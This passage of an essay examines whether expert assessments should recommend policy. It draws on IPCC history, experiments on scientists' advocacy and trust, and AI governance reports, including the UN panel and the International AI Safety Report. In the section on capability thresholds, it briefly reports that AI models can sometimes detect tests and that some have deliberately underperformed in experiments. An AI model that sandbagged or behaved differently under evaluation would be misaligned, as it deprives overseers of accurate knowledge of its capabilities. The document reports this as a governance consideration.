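Negotiators have used the IPCC's reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a *global stocktake*. In Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*, Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, says that IPCC authors and co-chairs took part in workshops for the first stocktake and could push back when countries made claims that the evidence did not support. That stocktake ended in 2023 and produced the agreement to move away from fossil fuels.

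Researchers disagree about whether the reports caused such agreements. Agrawala thought that neither the climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. De Pryck and Hulme report De Pryck's reply that people have claimed this link more often than they have shown it. But the protection argument requires only that governments with opposing interests accepted the reports as a common source of facts, which they did for most of the IPCC's history.

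American judges have accepted the IPCC's assessments too. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, relying heavily on assessments by the IPCC and other scientific bodies. Industry groups and several states sued, arguing among other things that the agency had handed its own judgement over to those bodies. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). It also upheld the agency's decision that the leaked emails and the errors in the IPCC's 2007 report did not justify reopening the question. The IPCC's evidence was therefore still usable in court after three years of attacks. In 2025, however, the Trump administration proposed to revoke the agency's finding.

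The rule did least for trust across party lines. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of liberal Democrats said they trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. The survey asked about climate scientists in general, many of whom freely recommend policies. But the IPCC assesses these scientists' work, and its neutrality did not prevent a 55-point gap.

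### Neutrality as an argument for delay

The IPCC's most serious current dispute is among the governments that stayed, which still have not agreed when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. That assessment began in July 2023. In earlier cycles, governments agreed on the timing within two years.

The working groups' co-chairs proposed to finish all three reports by September 2028, in time for the end of the second global stocktake that November. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want to publish the second and third reports in 2029. At a session in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the meeting with the budget also unsettled.

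Each side in the dispute over the IPCC's timetable accuses the other of politicising science. In February 2025, the Least Developed Countries, a group of 45 vulnerable states, said that any backtracking on the timetable would politicise science, according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment*. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that matching the reports to the UN talks threatens the IPCC's independence and could help to "advance a predetermined climate policy agenda" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026).

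Russia's argument applies neutrality too broadly. Publishing a report before a negotiation does not prescribe the outcome, and the IPCC's procedures call for coordinating its sessions with related international meetings where possible. Publishing late is no more neutral than publishing on time, because it helps governments that would rather negotiate without the latest evidence.

Some people who want more time have reasons other than stalling. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, argues that a fast process shuts out researchers from poorer countries, who need longer to publish their work and review drafts. De Pryck, whom Carbon Brief interviewed, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about inclusion.

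The dispute shows that the number of member governments is a limited measure of how well the reports are protected. Work on them continued after the United States left, but governments that remain can use the consensus rule to delay the reports until they are of little use to negotiators.

### A body that does not recommend and one that does

Nobody can test how the IPCC would have fared if it had made recommendations, but two other bodies show what can happen with and without a similar rule.

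The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. It does not estimate how many people will fall ill at ordinary levels of exposure, and it leaves regulation to governments. In March 2015 it classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans".

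Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, called the finding junk science and demanded a retraction. Republicans in Congress questioned the agency's American funding, and in 2018 the House science committee held a hearing on the agency's integrity. Critics accused the agency of ignoring evidence and of removing draft passages that suggested glyphosate was safe, charges similar to those made against Santer.

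The agency had recommended nothing, but California law requires the state to list chemicals that the agency identifies as causes of cancer, and thousands of people with cancer were suing Monsanto. Bayer, which bought the company in 2018, later agreed to pay around $10 billion to settle most of the claims. With that much money at stake, Monsanto had reason to fight the finding whether or not any advice came with it.

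The comparison shows that avoiding recommendations doesn't prevent a political attack on a costly finding, but it doesn't show how much worse the attack would have been if the agency had called for a ban. The science on glyphosate was also disputed in a way that human-caused warming is not. European and American regulators concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, so the agency would have faced some criticism anyway.

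The UK's Climate Change Committee, by contrast, does make recommendations. The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires it to advise the government on *carbon budgets*, which here means legal limits on the country's emissions over five-year periods. Ministers may choose a different limit from the one the committee recommends, but they must publish their reasons.

Parliament passed the Act with only a handful of votes against, and for more than a decade Labour and Conservative-led governments mostly followed the committee's expert advice. They set the first six carbon budgets in line with it. In 2019 the committee recommended a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, and a Conservative government wrote it into law within weeks.

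This counts against any claim that an assessment inevitably loses cross-party support if it makes recommendations. It is weaker evidence that the IPCC could safely recommend policies. The main parties agreed on climate policy before they created the committee, so that agreement may explain their support for it. The committee also advises only one government, which asked for the advice, and a former Conservative minister chaired it for most of its history. Much of its advice is also conditional, because it sets out what meeting a target in the Act would require.

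That support has since broken down. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act, arguing that its targets made energy more expensive. Repeal would remove the committee's legal basis. Defenders of the IPCC's rule could cite this as a risk of being tied to a policy, because a party that turns against the targets has a reason to abolish the body that recommends them. But the United States left the IPCC in January 2026, even though the IPCC had recommended no targets.

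## Do recommendations cost scientists the public's trust?

Since the 2010 review warned the IPCC against advocacy, researchers have run randomised experiments, mostly in the United States, on whether advocacy reduces scientists' credibility. In most of them, a scientist who recommended a popular policy lost no credibility. Recommending some unpopular policies did reduce credibility, and when a scientific journal endorsed a presidential candidate, his opponent's supporters trusted the journal much less.

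### One scientist, six posts

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked 1,235 Americans to read a short biography of an invented expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The biography introduced him as either a climate scientist or a television weatherman. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes the six posts, which the researchers assigned at random:

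1. a recent finding, that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million;
2. the risks and impacts of climate change;
3. the pros and cons of two policies for limiting it;
4. a call for action, without saying what action;
5. a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants;
6. a call to build more nuclear power plants.

Only the nuclear post lowered Wilson's credibility, and some of the same researchers called such losses slight in a later paper. The coal post also recommended a specific policy but did not measurably lower his credibility. In the third post, Wilson acted much like Pielke's honest broker, and readers found him no more credible than when he simply called for action.

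Kotcher's team noted that just over half of Americans polled in 2014 opposed new nuclear plants, and suggested that some readers suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power.

One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that conservatives found Wilson less credible than other readers did, whether he advocated something or kept to the facts.

The finding of "no measurable harm" does not rule out a small one. About 200 people read each post, and a comparison between groups of that size would usually miss a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia welcomed the study but warned scientists not to mistake it for a "green light" to say anything they liked.

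### Popular and unpopular policies

In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) used Wilson again in a larger experiment. They showed 2,453 Americans part of a newspaper article in which he described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some readers saw only this description, while others also saw him recommend either a mild policy or a more controversial one. For flu, the mild policy was to put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was to require everybody to get a flu shot every year.

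Readers rated his credibility from 1 to 8. The table shows how their ratings differed from those of readers who saw only the dangers. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Topic | Mild policy | Controversial policy | How controversial readers found the latter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | 3.64 |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 | 3.51 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 | 3.25 |
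| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | 3.20 |

Recommending compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation. No other recommendation clearly lowered it, and three of the eight raised it. His readers may have wanted an expert to warn them of a danger and also tell them what to do about it.

Among the four controversial policies, Wilson did worse when readers found his proposal more controversial, but four are too few to establish a pattern, and the mild policies don't follow it. Beall and colleagues think the particular policy mattered more than how controversial it was. A compulsory injection affects everyone, while limits on building near the coast, the controversial policy for severe weather, affect few people directly.

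Readers who saw the scientist recommend a policy were more likely to think he wanted to persuade them, but they did not find him less credible for it. On flu and climate change, those who thought he was trying to persuade people rated him as more credible. Readers rated him as less credible if they thought he was promoting himself. Their political ideology made little difference to the results.

Other studies are less encouraging for advocates. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a large American experiment, cites a 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do. *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and finds that results often differ,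 partly because studies use different methods and look at different kinds of advocacy.

### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the following summer, in which half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

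Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their confidence that the journal was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their confidence that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' confidence barely changed, rising by 0.11 on the first measure and showing no clear change on the second.

Zhang also offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, while the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters who had read about the design, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article. Reading about the endorsement instead cut that share by 14 percentage points, so some people passed up health information because of who was offering it. It also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The endorsement had little or no effect on either side's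 views of the candidates.

This is the best evidence that political statements can damage a scientific institution, but endorsing a candidate is very different from recommending a policy. The message also included *Nature*'s criticism of Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the experiment cannot show whether that criticism alone would have done as much harm. This matters because an assessment might well criticise a government's policies but is very unlikely to endorse a candidate.

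### Why the results differ

Donner proposed a scale of advocacy that runs from stating facts to supporting an action to urging political tactics such as protest. Zhang places the endorsement near the top of the scale and Kotcher's posts lower, which would explain why the endorsement did more damage. But the scale cannot explain why the post supporting nuclear power did worse than the one supporting limits on coal, since both supported a specific policy.

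A second explanation is that people who aren't sure how far to trust a source judge it partly by whether it agrees with them. Suppose that a reader is 80% sure that a scientist is impartial. She dislikes nuclear power, and thinks that an impartial scientist would have a 20% chance of recommending it and a biased one a 60% chance. If he does recommend it, the probability that he is impartial falls to

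(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16/0.28, or about 57%.

Another reader likes nuclear power and thinks an impartial scientist would have an 80% chance of recommending it. With the other figures unchanged, her confidence that the scientist is impartial rises to 0.64/0.76, or about 84%. The recommendation lowers the first reader's confidence by 23 points and raises the second reader's by only 4. These figures are invented, but *Nature*'s endorsement had a similarly lopsided effect.

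The same reasoning applies to findings. Someone who is sure that humans are not warming the planet has a reason to distrust a scientist who says they are, even if the scientist recommends nothing. This could be why conservatives marked Wilson down for every post. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) uses an experiment with 2,545 Americans to explore the related idea that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change also shapes their view of the scientists. If findings themselves cause distrust, neutrality can spare the IPCC only the distrust that a recommendation would add.

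People who already expect scientists to advocate probably lose less trust when they see it happen. Among Trump supporters, Zhang found that those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been certain of it. A critic who already believes that the IPCC campaigns for carbon taxes would therefore have less trust left to lose if it started to. The IPCC would risk losing more trust among conservatives who have no firm view of it.

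Support for a policy can also become a sign of party loyalty. None of Wilson's posts was openly partisan, and readers rated all of them as more scientific than political. If one party had been campaigning against limits on coal at the time, the fifth post might have looked more like a partisan endorsement.

### Do people want scientists to advocate?

In *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) surveyed climate scientists and about 900 members of the public in Germany and the United States. One of the team reported in Scientific American that 70% of the Germans and 74% of the Americans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. The scientists were more reluctant.

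A much larger survey, of 71,922 people, found less support for policy advocacy (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*). Of those surveyed, 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and about a quarter took no side on questions of this kind, so support was probably closer to half than to 70%. By comparison, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science.

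The answers may overstate how much advocacy people would accept, because respondents who agree that scientists should advocate policies are probably not picturing policies they strongly oppose. The survey also found that people who already trusted scientists were the most supportive of their taking part in policymaking, while conservatives and people on the right tended to disapprove. Approval from people who already trust scientists is a weak guide to setting a rule meant to keep the trust of sceptics.

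In most of the 68 countries studied, unlike in the United States, researchers found no clear link between political orientation and trust in scientists. In some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more.

American distrust of climate scientists goes beyond objections to their advice. Pew's 2016 polling, which found the 55-point gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, also asked about scientists' motives. *There is not one public* reports that only 32% of American adults thought the best available science influenced climate researchers' findings most of the time, and only 23% thought concern for the public's best interests did. These questions, like the one about trust, were about climate scientists in general, not the IPCC.

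The two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who publicly acknowledge their values may also seem less credible. The effect depended on whether citizens shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion went against them, and whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy. Brown and Havstad want scientists to disclose their value judgements. They may be right on ethical grounds, but scientists should not count on disclosure to increase public trust.

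*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that an American panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025 viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because respondents thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists were less politicised. An AI assessment that recommended a policy might therefore meet less partisan hostility than the IPCC would, at least until the parties take firmer sides on AI. This is a guess, because the survey measured opinions of AI scientists in general, not reactions to their advice.

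### From Dr Wilson to the IPCC

These studies mostly measured how ordinary people reacted to a single message. The IPCC also has to keep the support of governments, which may trust the authors but still object to a sentence that weakens their position in treaty talks. A government might stop cooperating even if a survey showed no loss of trust.

Beall and colleagues point out that their readers saw no opposing message, whereas a lobbying group that disliked an IPCC recommendation could quote it for years. The experiments don't show how that repetition would affect trust. Zhang also didn't test how long the effect of a single message lasted.

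Average opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority*, a review by Cologna and colleagues concluded that distrust of climate scientists comes from a powerful minority. A national survey would show almost no change if a recommendation didn't affect most people's trust but gave a few hostile legislators a reason to cut funding.

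The *Nature* experiment is closer to the IPCC's situation in one respect, because it tested trust in an institution. Trust in the journal fell about four to seven times as much as trust in scientists in general. An assessment body that made an unpopular recommendation might likewise lose much more trust than scientists in general would.

Scientists also worry about what their colleagues think of them. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes two fears: that advocacy will damage the public's view of science, and that other scientists will doubt an advocate's objectivity. Surveys of the public can test only the first fear, but the second could matter more to the IPCC, which depends on unpaid experts being willing to put their names to its reports.

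### A direct test

A better experiment would give each reader one of three versions of an assessment, all with the same summary of climate findings. The first would end there, the second would add a chapter comparing several policies, and the third would add a chapter of similar length recommending one of them, such as a carbon tax. Including the comparison chapter would help show whether readers react to the recommendation or to any discussion of policy.

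Researchers would then ask readers how much they trusted the report and believed its findings, and whether they wanted to read more of it. They should also ask what readers thought the report had recommended, since neutrality can't reassure people who don't notice it. Half the readers in each group would next see a politician accuse the report's authors of pushing a carbon tax, followed by the authors' reply. For the neutral versions, the authors could truthfully reply that they had recommended nothing, and the experiment would show whether that helped.

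The sample would need to be large, because the effects may be small and the two parties may react differently. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, researchers would need about 400 people in each group. With three versions, that means 1,200 Republicans and 1,200 Democrats. Studying the politician's attack separately would double those numbers. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

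Few ministries would supply hundreds of officials for a study, so researchers could show each official several short reports, some with recommendations and some without, and ask which they would cite in a briefing for their minister. The officials should come from governments with opposing interests, including oil exporters and countries that want faster cuts in emissions.

If Republicans believed the findings equally in all three versions, even after the politician's attack, neutrality would be doing little to protect them from partisan distrust. If they believed the same findings less when a recommendation for a carbon tax followed, that would support Bengio's claim that recommendations "pollute" the evidence. Officials might react differently. For example, they might trust the version with recommendations just as much but refuse to cite it.

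## Can AI reports discuss pauses, thresholds and regulation without prescribing?

The United Nations (2026) preliminary report, released in July, contains several sentences that sound like advice, and no government delegates were there to remove them. The International AI Safety Report is more careful, but it also contains less about what governments could do.

### The UN panel's wording

The table classifies seven passages from the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as descriptive, conditional, evaluative or prescriptive, and includes suggested wording that would follow the rule more closely. "Agentic AI" means systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

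| Passage | Kind | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI is "a step change that demands action" | Prescriptive, though it names no action | Institutions that oversee software with a person in charge are a poor fit for agents that act alone. A government that wants someone to answer for an agent's mistakes would need rules on who that is. |
| "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture" | Prescriptive | Removing harmful posts does not change how platforms target and amplify content. A government that wants to change that would need rules for the systems themselves. |
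| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Conditional, but the authors adopt the goal | A government that wants companies to spend more on safety could use liability, fines or compulsory testing. Evidence on how well each works is thin. |
| Banning minors from all generative AI "would conflict with" useful applications and "will not protect adults" | Descriptive, but one-sided | A ban would keep children away from harmful chatbots, as far as officials could enforce it, and also from useful tutoring and health tools. |
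| The proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" | Conditional, with the goal unstated | Countries that want to build their own models could share the cost through a global fund or a regional group. |
| "A balanced approach to AI governance" would combine hard and soft law | Evaluative | Governments can pass binding laws, rely on voluntary standards, or do both. Few people have measured the results. |
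| The UN is "one promising option" for hosting talks on AI | Evaluative | A UN platform would admit every country. A smaller forum might reach agreement faster. |

Only the first two passages clearly prescribe. "Demands action" is vague, like the Facebook post in which the fictional Dr Wilson called for action on climate change without saying what kind. The sentences after it are more specific. The panel writes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to take account of who controls an agent, and that the aim is for society not to create or release any system "with a potential for catastrophic harm".

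Taken literally, this goal accepts no risk of catastrophe at all. The panel also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. Anyone who accepted both the goal and these findings would have a strong case for halting work on the most capable agents. But the report has no passage on pausing, and the panel probably didn't mean to call for a pause. It could have avoided the problem by writing that a government would need such rules if it wanted to keep the risk of catastrophe low, which leaves open how low.

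The sentence about system architecture comes from the panel's summary of its findings on human rights and democracy, so Ressa was close to the report's text when she called for the same shift at the July briefing. A government could accept the underlying finding that design decisions cause harm and still prefer to police individual pieces of content, perhaps because it fears giving officials power over what algorithms show people.

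To say that "legal incentives are needed" is to assume that companies will not make their systems safe enough without legal pressure, and that legal pressure would work. The panel has little basis for the second assumption. It counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from codes of ethics to binding laws, and says that evidence of their real-world effectiveness is thin. This lack of evidence also undermines its preference for mixing hard and soft law. Calling that mix "balanced" praises it, and implies that a government that wanted only binding rules, or none, would have an unbalanced approach.

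The passage on minors recommends nothing, but it gives two arguments against a ban and none for it. The second, that a ban would not protect adults, is odd because the purpose of barring children from chatbots is to protect children. The panel itself describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a companion chatbot seemed to encourage him, according to his mother's testimony to Congress.

A fair comparison would weigh such cases against what children would lose, which depends on the product. The panel reports a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved their performance in maths practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse on a later test. A version that guided them with hints improved practice performance by 127% and reduced the later drop in performance. An assessment could report these results and compare a full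 ban with restrictions on particular features, which legislators are also debating.

The remarks about the Global Fund and a UN platform are mild, but they favour the organisation that set up the panel. Guterres proposed both the fund and the panel's members. The panel lists alternatives to the platform where governments, developers and scientists already meet, such as AI summits and standards bodies, but it describes each as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and mentions no drawbacks of using the UN. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives some drawbacks of international coordination in general, including that it can constrain national sovereignty and that countries with different values may negotiate for a long time.

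### How the International AI Safety Report avoids advice

Bengio and colleagues promise not to make "specific policy recommendations". The UN panel writes that legal incentives are needed, while Bengio and colleagues explain that companies may spend too little on safety because AI systems often harm people other than the companies' customers, so the companies do not bear the full cost. They add that some experts expect liability law to help protect victims, but that victims may struggle to trace a harm to one design choice or one company. A minister could use this passage to argue for or against new liability rules.

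Reporting other people's recommendations helps a report follow the rule against prescribing policy, but it isn't always neutral. In a passage on voluntary self-regulation, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have argued outside audits could strengthen risk management, and they cite nobody who disagrees. Readers could reasonably take this as approval.

Some of their conditional sentences do better at avoiding prescription. Thieves who stole a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Closing the gaps in security "would require substantial investments" in hardware, software, staff and buildings. A government that thinks theft is unlikely can accept this sentence and still decide not to invest.

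The same volume includes advice from politicians. In a foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes that gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation" and that the report "highlights" capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical ways to reduce serious failures. The report describes these measures but includes doubts about how well they work, so his summary suggests that readers can easily mistake description for endorsement.

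### Pauses as company policy

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to take a certain step if a model turns out to have a certain ability. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security and monitor how people use a model if tests show that it could give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks, and many of these plans are based on such commitments. The table shows what five companies had promised to do at a high level of risk, according to Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025.

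| Developer | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Meta | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| Amazon | "Critical" capability threshold | Do not release the model to the public without appropriate safeguards |
| Microsoft | "High" or "critical" risk | Carry out further review and add safeguards |
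| NVIDIA | Highest of five risk scores | Have an independent committee approve a detailed risk assessment |

A "critical" rating would stop development at Meta but lead to further review and safeguards at Microsoft. The two companies may also mean different things by "critical".

Bengio and colleagues report these promises without endorsing them, so they are not recommending a pause. They also give reasons to doubt that the promises will work. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep them, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled some better than others.

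However, their sections on policy challenges and risk management practices do not discuss a pause that a government would order or that several would agree on. The closest they come is a short entry on "red lines", or limits that nobody may cross, which mentions that such limits are hard to agree on and enforce. Critics of the IPCC's scenarios have pointed out that leaving out an option isn't neutral, because it makes carrying on look like the only course. The authors could reply that they review research, and that there may be little on government pauses. In that case, they could list the subject as a gap in the evidence, as they do with many others.

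A passage on pauses would not have to prescribe one. It could answer questions such as these:

- **Which training runs would the pause cover?** Governments could choose them by computing power, by what earlier models could do, or by purpose.
- **How could anyone check?** Hardware monitoring can help verify that only authorised programs are running on a chip, but it cannot detect every threat, and some methods need specialised equipment.
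- **What would people lose?** The benefits of new models, for example in medicine, would arrive later.
- **What would happen if some developers carried on?** Firms that delay a model for more testing already risk losing customers to less cautious ones.
- **What would end the pause?** It could have a fixed date, or last until developers met a safety standard.

Someone who opposed a pause would have as much use for the answers as someone who wanted one.

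### Thresholds, open weights and laws

Some governments set stricter requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or *compute*. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but it is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers increasingly improve their models by letting them compute for longer while answering a question. A threshold for training compute doesn't count this extra computing. The finding weakens the case for such a threshold, but it doesn't settle whether legislators should lower it, add a second test or drop the rule.

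*Capability thresholds* depend on what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. They are closer to what people worry about but harder to apply, because models can sometimes detect tests, and some have underperformed in experiments.

Bengio and colleagues handle risk tolerance best when discussing *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. These models help researchers and poorer countries, but users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it is public. For models too weak to be dangerous, they write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, "though this depends on relevant decisionmakers' risk tolerance". This wording leaves the value judgement to the reader, unlike the UN panel's sentence about catastrophic harm.

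The UN panel treats openness less evenly, and both supporters and opponents of openness could find passages to quote. It calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape", but warns that developers have almost no ability to limit misuse after releasing a model's weights. It rates their ability to limit misuse of closed models as the highest possible "but currently insufficient".

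The choice of measure can also favour a policy. One measure is a model's *marginal risk*, which is how much its release adds to the risk from models and other tools that people already have. If a similar model is already available, releasing another adds little marginal risk, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate into a large increase. Readers need both the marginal and the total risk, because reporting only the first would help people who want to release models and reporting only the second would help people who want to stop them.

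Bengio and colleagues mostly describe existing regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, a California transparency law and South Korea's framework act. They reasonably consider it too early to assess these laws' effects in detail, but they do not compare the laws with stricter ones or with having none. Pielke would want an assessment to cover those options too, as would Edenhofer and Kowarsch.

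### Does the evidence dilemma favour early action?

The two assessments describe the evidence dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late. The UN press release does the same, and quotes Guterres as saying that "the cost of waiting is rising". If only waiting carries a risk, governments face no dilemma and should act now.

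People who favour early action can point out that legislation often takes years, while AI systems improve from month to month. A government that waits for conclusive evidence before drafting a law will therefore start late and then lose more time while the law is drafted and passed. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model. At the launch, Guterres also argued that if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules, governments and citizens will lose influence over where it leads (UN News, 2026).

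People who would rather wait can reply that a law that takes years to pass may also take years to repeal, and that rules can quickly become outdated, as limits on training compute show. Delaying a technology can also do permanent harm, for example if patients die before a new drug reaches them. Governments are uncertain about every new technology, so if uncertainty alone justified early action, they would have to regulate every one before they understood it.

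The UN panel accepts that governing under uncertainty is normal, but thinks AI is different because capabilities outpace regulation, a few companies build the leading models, agents can act on their own, and some mistakes are irreversible. These are good reasons to think waiting is unusually risky, but they do not show that the measures governments could take today would work.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, in which case it will do 100 units of harm. A precaution costs 10 units and prevents all the harm. A government can pay for it now, or wait for conclusive evidence and pay only if the danger is real. Let *q* be the chance that a real danger does its harm before the evidence arrives. The expected cost of waiting is then

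0.2 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 2 + 18*q*.

Acting now costs 10, so it is cheaper if *q* is above 8/18, or about 44%. But if the precaution prevents only half the harm, acting now has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20. Waiting costs

0.2 × [100*q* + 60(1 − *q*)] = 12 + 8*q*,

which is never more than 20. In that case acting now is never the cheaper choice, however late the evidence comes.

The evidence dilemma therefore favours early action only when evidence is likely to come too late and the available measures are cheap and effective. Assessors can estimate all three without recommending anything, although governments will still disagree about how to weigh the harms against the costs.

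Measures that produce evidence may appeal to both sides. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce some, such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They can provide evidence sooner, even if they prevent little harm themselves. But companies must spend time and money on them, so telling governments in an assessment to start with them would be a recommendation.

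### A pause that two governments can judge differently

Deciding whether to halt a training run is harder, because people disagree about how much risk to accept as well as about how large the risk is. The following figures are also invented. Experts put the chance that a planned training run will lead to a catastrophe at between 0.1% and 2%. One government will accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Another expects great benefits from the model and will accept up to 1 in 20, or 5%. An assessment could serve both with a finding like this:

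> Experts' estimates of the chance that this training run will lead to a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 2%. To stay within a limit of 0.01%, the developer would have to cancel the run or reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 200. All the estimates are within a limit of 5%. For limits between 0.1% and 2%, whether the run is within the limit depends on which experts are right.

The first government would conclude that the run must stop and the second that it may go ahead, but neither would have to dispute the evidence. A verdict such as "a pause is needed" or "the risk is acceptable" would suit only one of them. A third government with a limit of 1 in 100 would learn that it needs to look into why the experts disagree.

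The authors would also have to say whether the limit applies to each run or to all the runs in a year. If developers carried out ten such runs in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be between about 1% and 18%. A government that accepts a risk of 1 in 20 for each run might not accept 18% for the year.

Stopping a run also reduces the risk only if something changes as a result. Suppose the experts think that a year's work on safeguards would halve the risk if all the leading developers paused. They also think that if only one paused, a rival would soon carry out a similar run. A pause by all of them would lower the estimates to between 0.05% and 1%, which is still too high for the first government, so it would have to extend the pause. A pause by one developer would barely reduce the risk for anyone. Without this information, the first government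 could order a halt at home that did almost nothing to protect its people.

Even with this wording, the finding depends on values. Somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and whom to ask, and the experts are making judgements about an event that has never happened. If the authors asked only employees of AI companies, or only campaigners, the range might look quite different. They should say whom they asked and why, and could show each group's estimates separately.

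### The missing goal

IPCC authors can base conditional advice on the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, as they do with the carbon budget. Governments have no comparable goal for AI. They have not agreed on what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable, how capable models may become or how fast developers may proceed.

Governments have agreed on more general aims, including "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology" in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, which the UN panel quotes. But a government that wants to halt a training run and one that wants to continue it could both claim to be doing this. The compact's aims are too vague for a report to show which policies would follow from them.

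A numerical goal would also be hard to use. Scientists can measure how far the planet has warmed, but developers cannot yet give reliable figures for how likely an AI system is to behave harmfully. Even if every government agreed on a limit of 1 in 10,000, nobody could confirm that a developer had kept to it. Bengio and colleagues note that company safety plans typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

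The problem is less serious for harms that existing law covers. Discrimination is illegal in most countries, so authors can describe what a government would need to do to enforce its own law when an employer uses a biased AI system. The UN panel discusses deepfakes in elections with reference to rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, such as privacy and taking part in public affairs. The countries that joined the treaty have accepted its aims, though lawyers may disagree about what it requires. Authors most lack an agreed goal when they write about catastrophic risk, which is also the subject where a pause is most likely to come up.

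### What could take its place

Assessors could use limits set in law. Legislatures have the authority to decide how much risk their citizens should bear, and an author can write "to comply with the EU's AI Act" without endorsing the Act. But laws apply only in some places, and the UN panel describes some of them as contradictory. The laws that Bengio and colleagues discuss mostly require companies to assess risks, publish information and report incidents, and none, as they describe it, sets a maximum chance of catastrophe. Relying on one country's law in a global assessment would also look like an endorsement of that law, so assessors would need to compare several.

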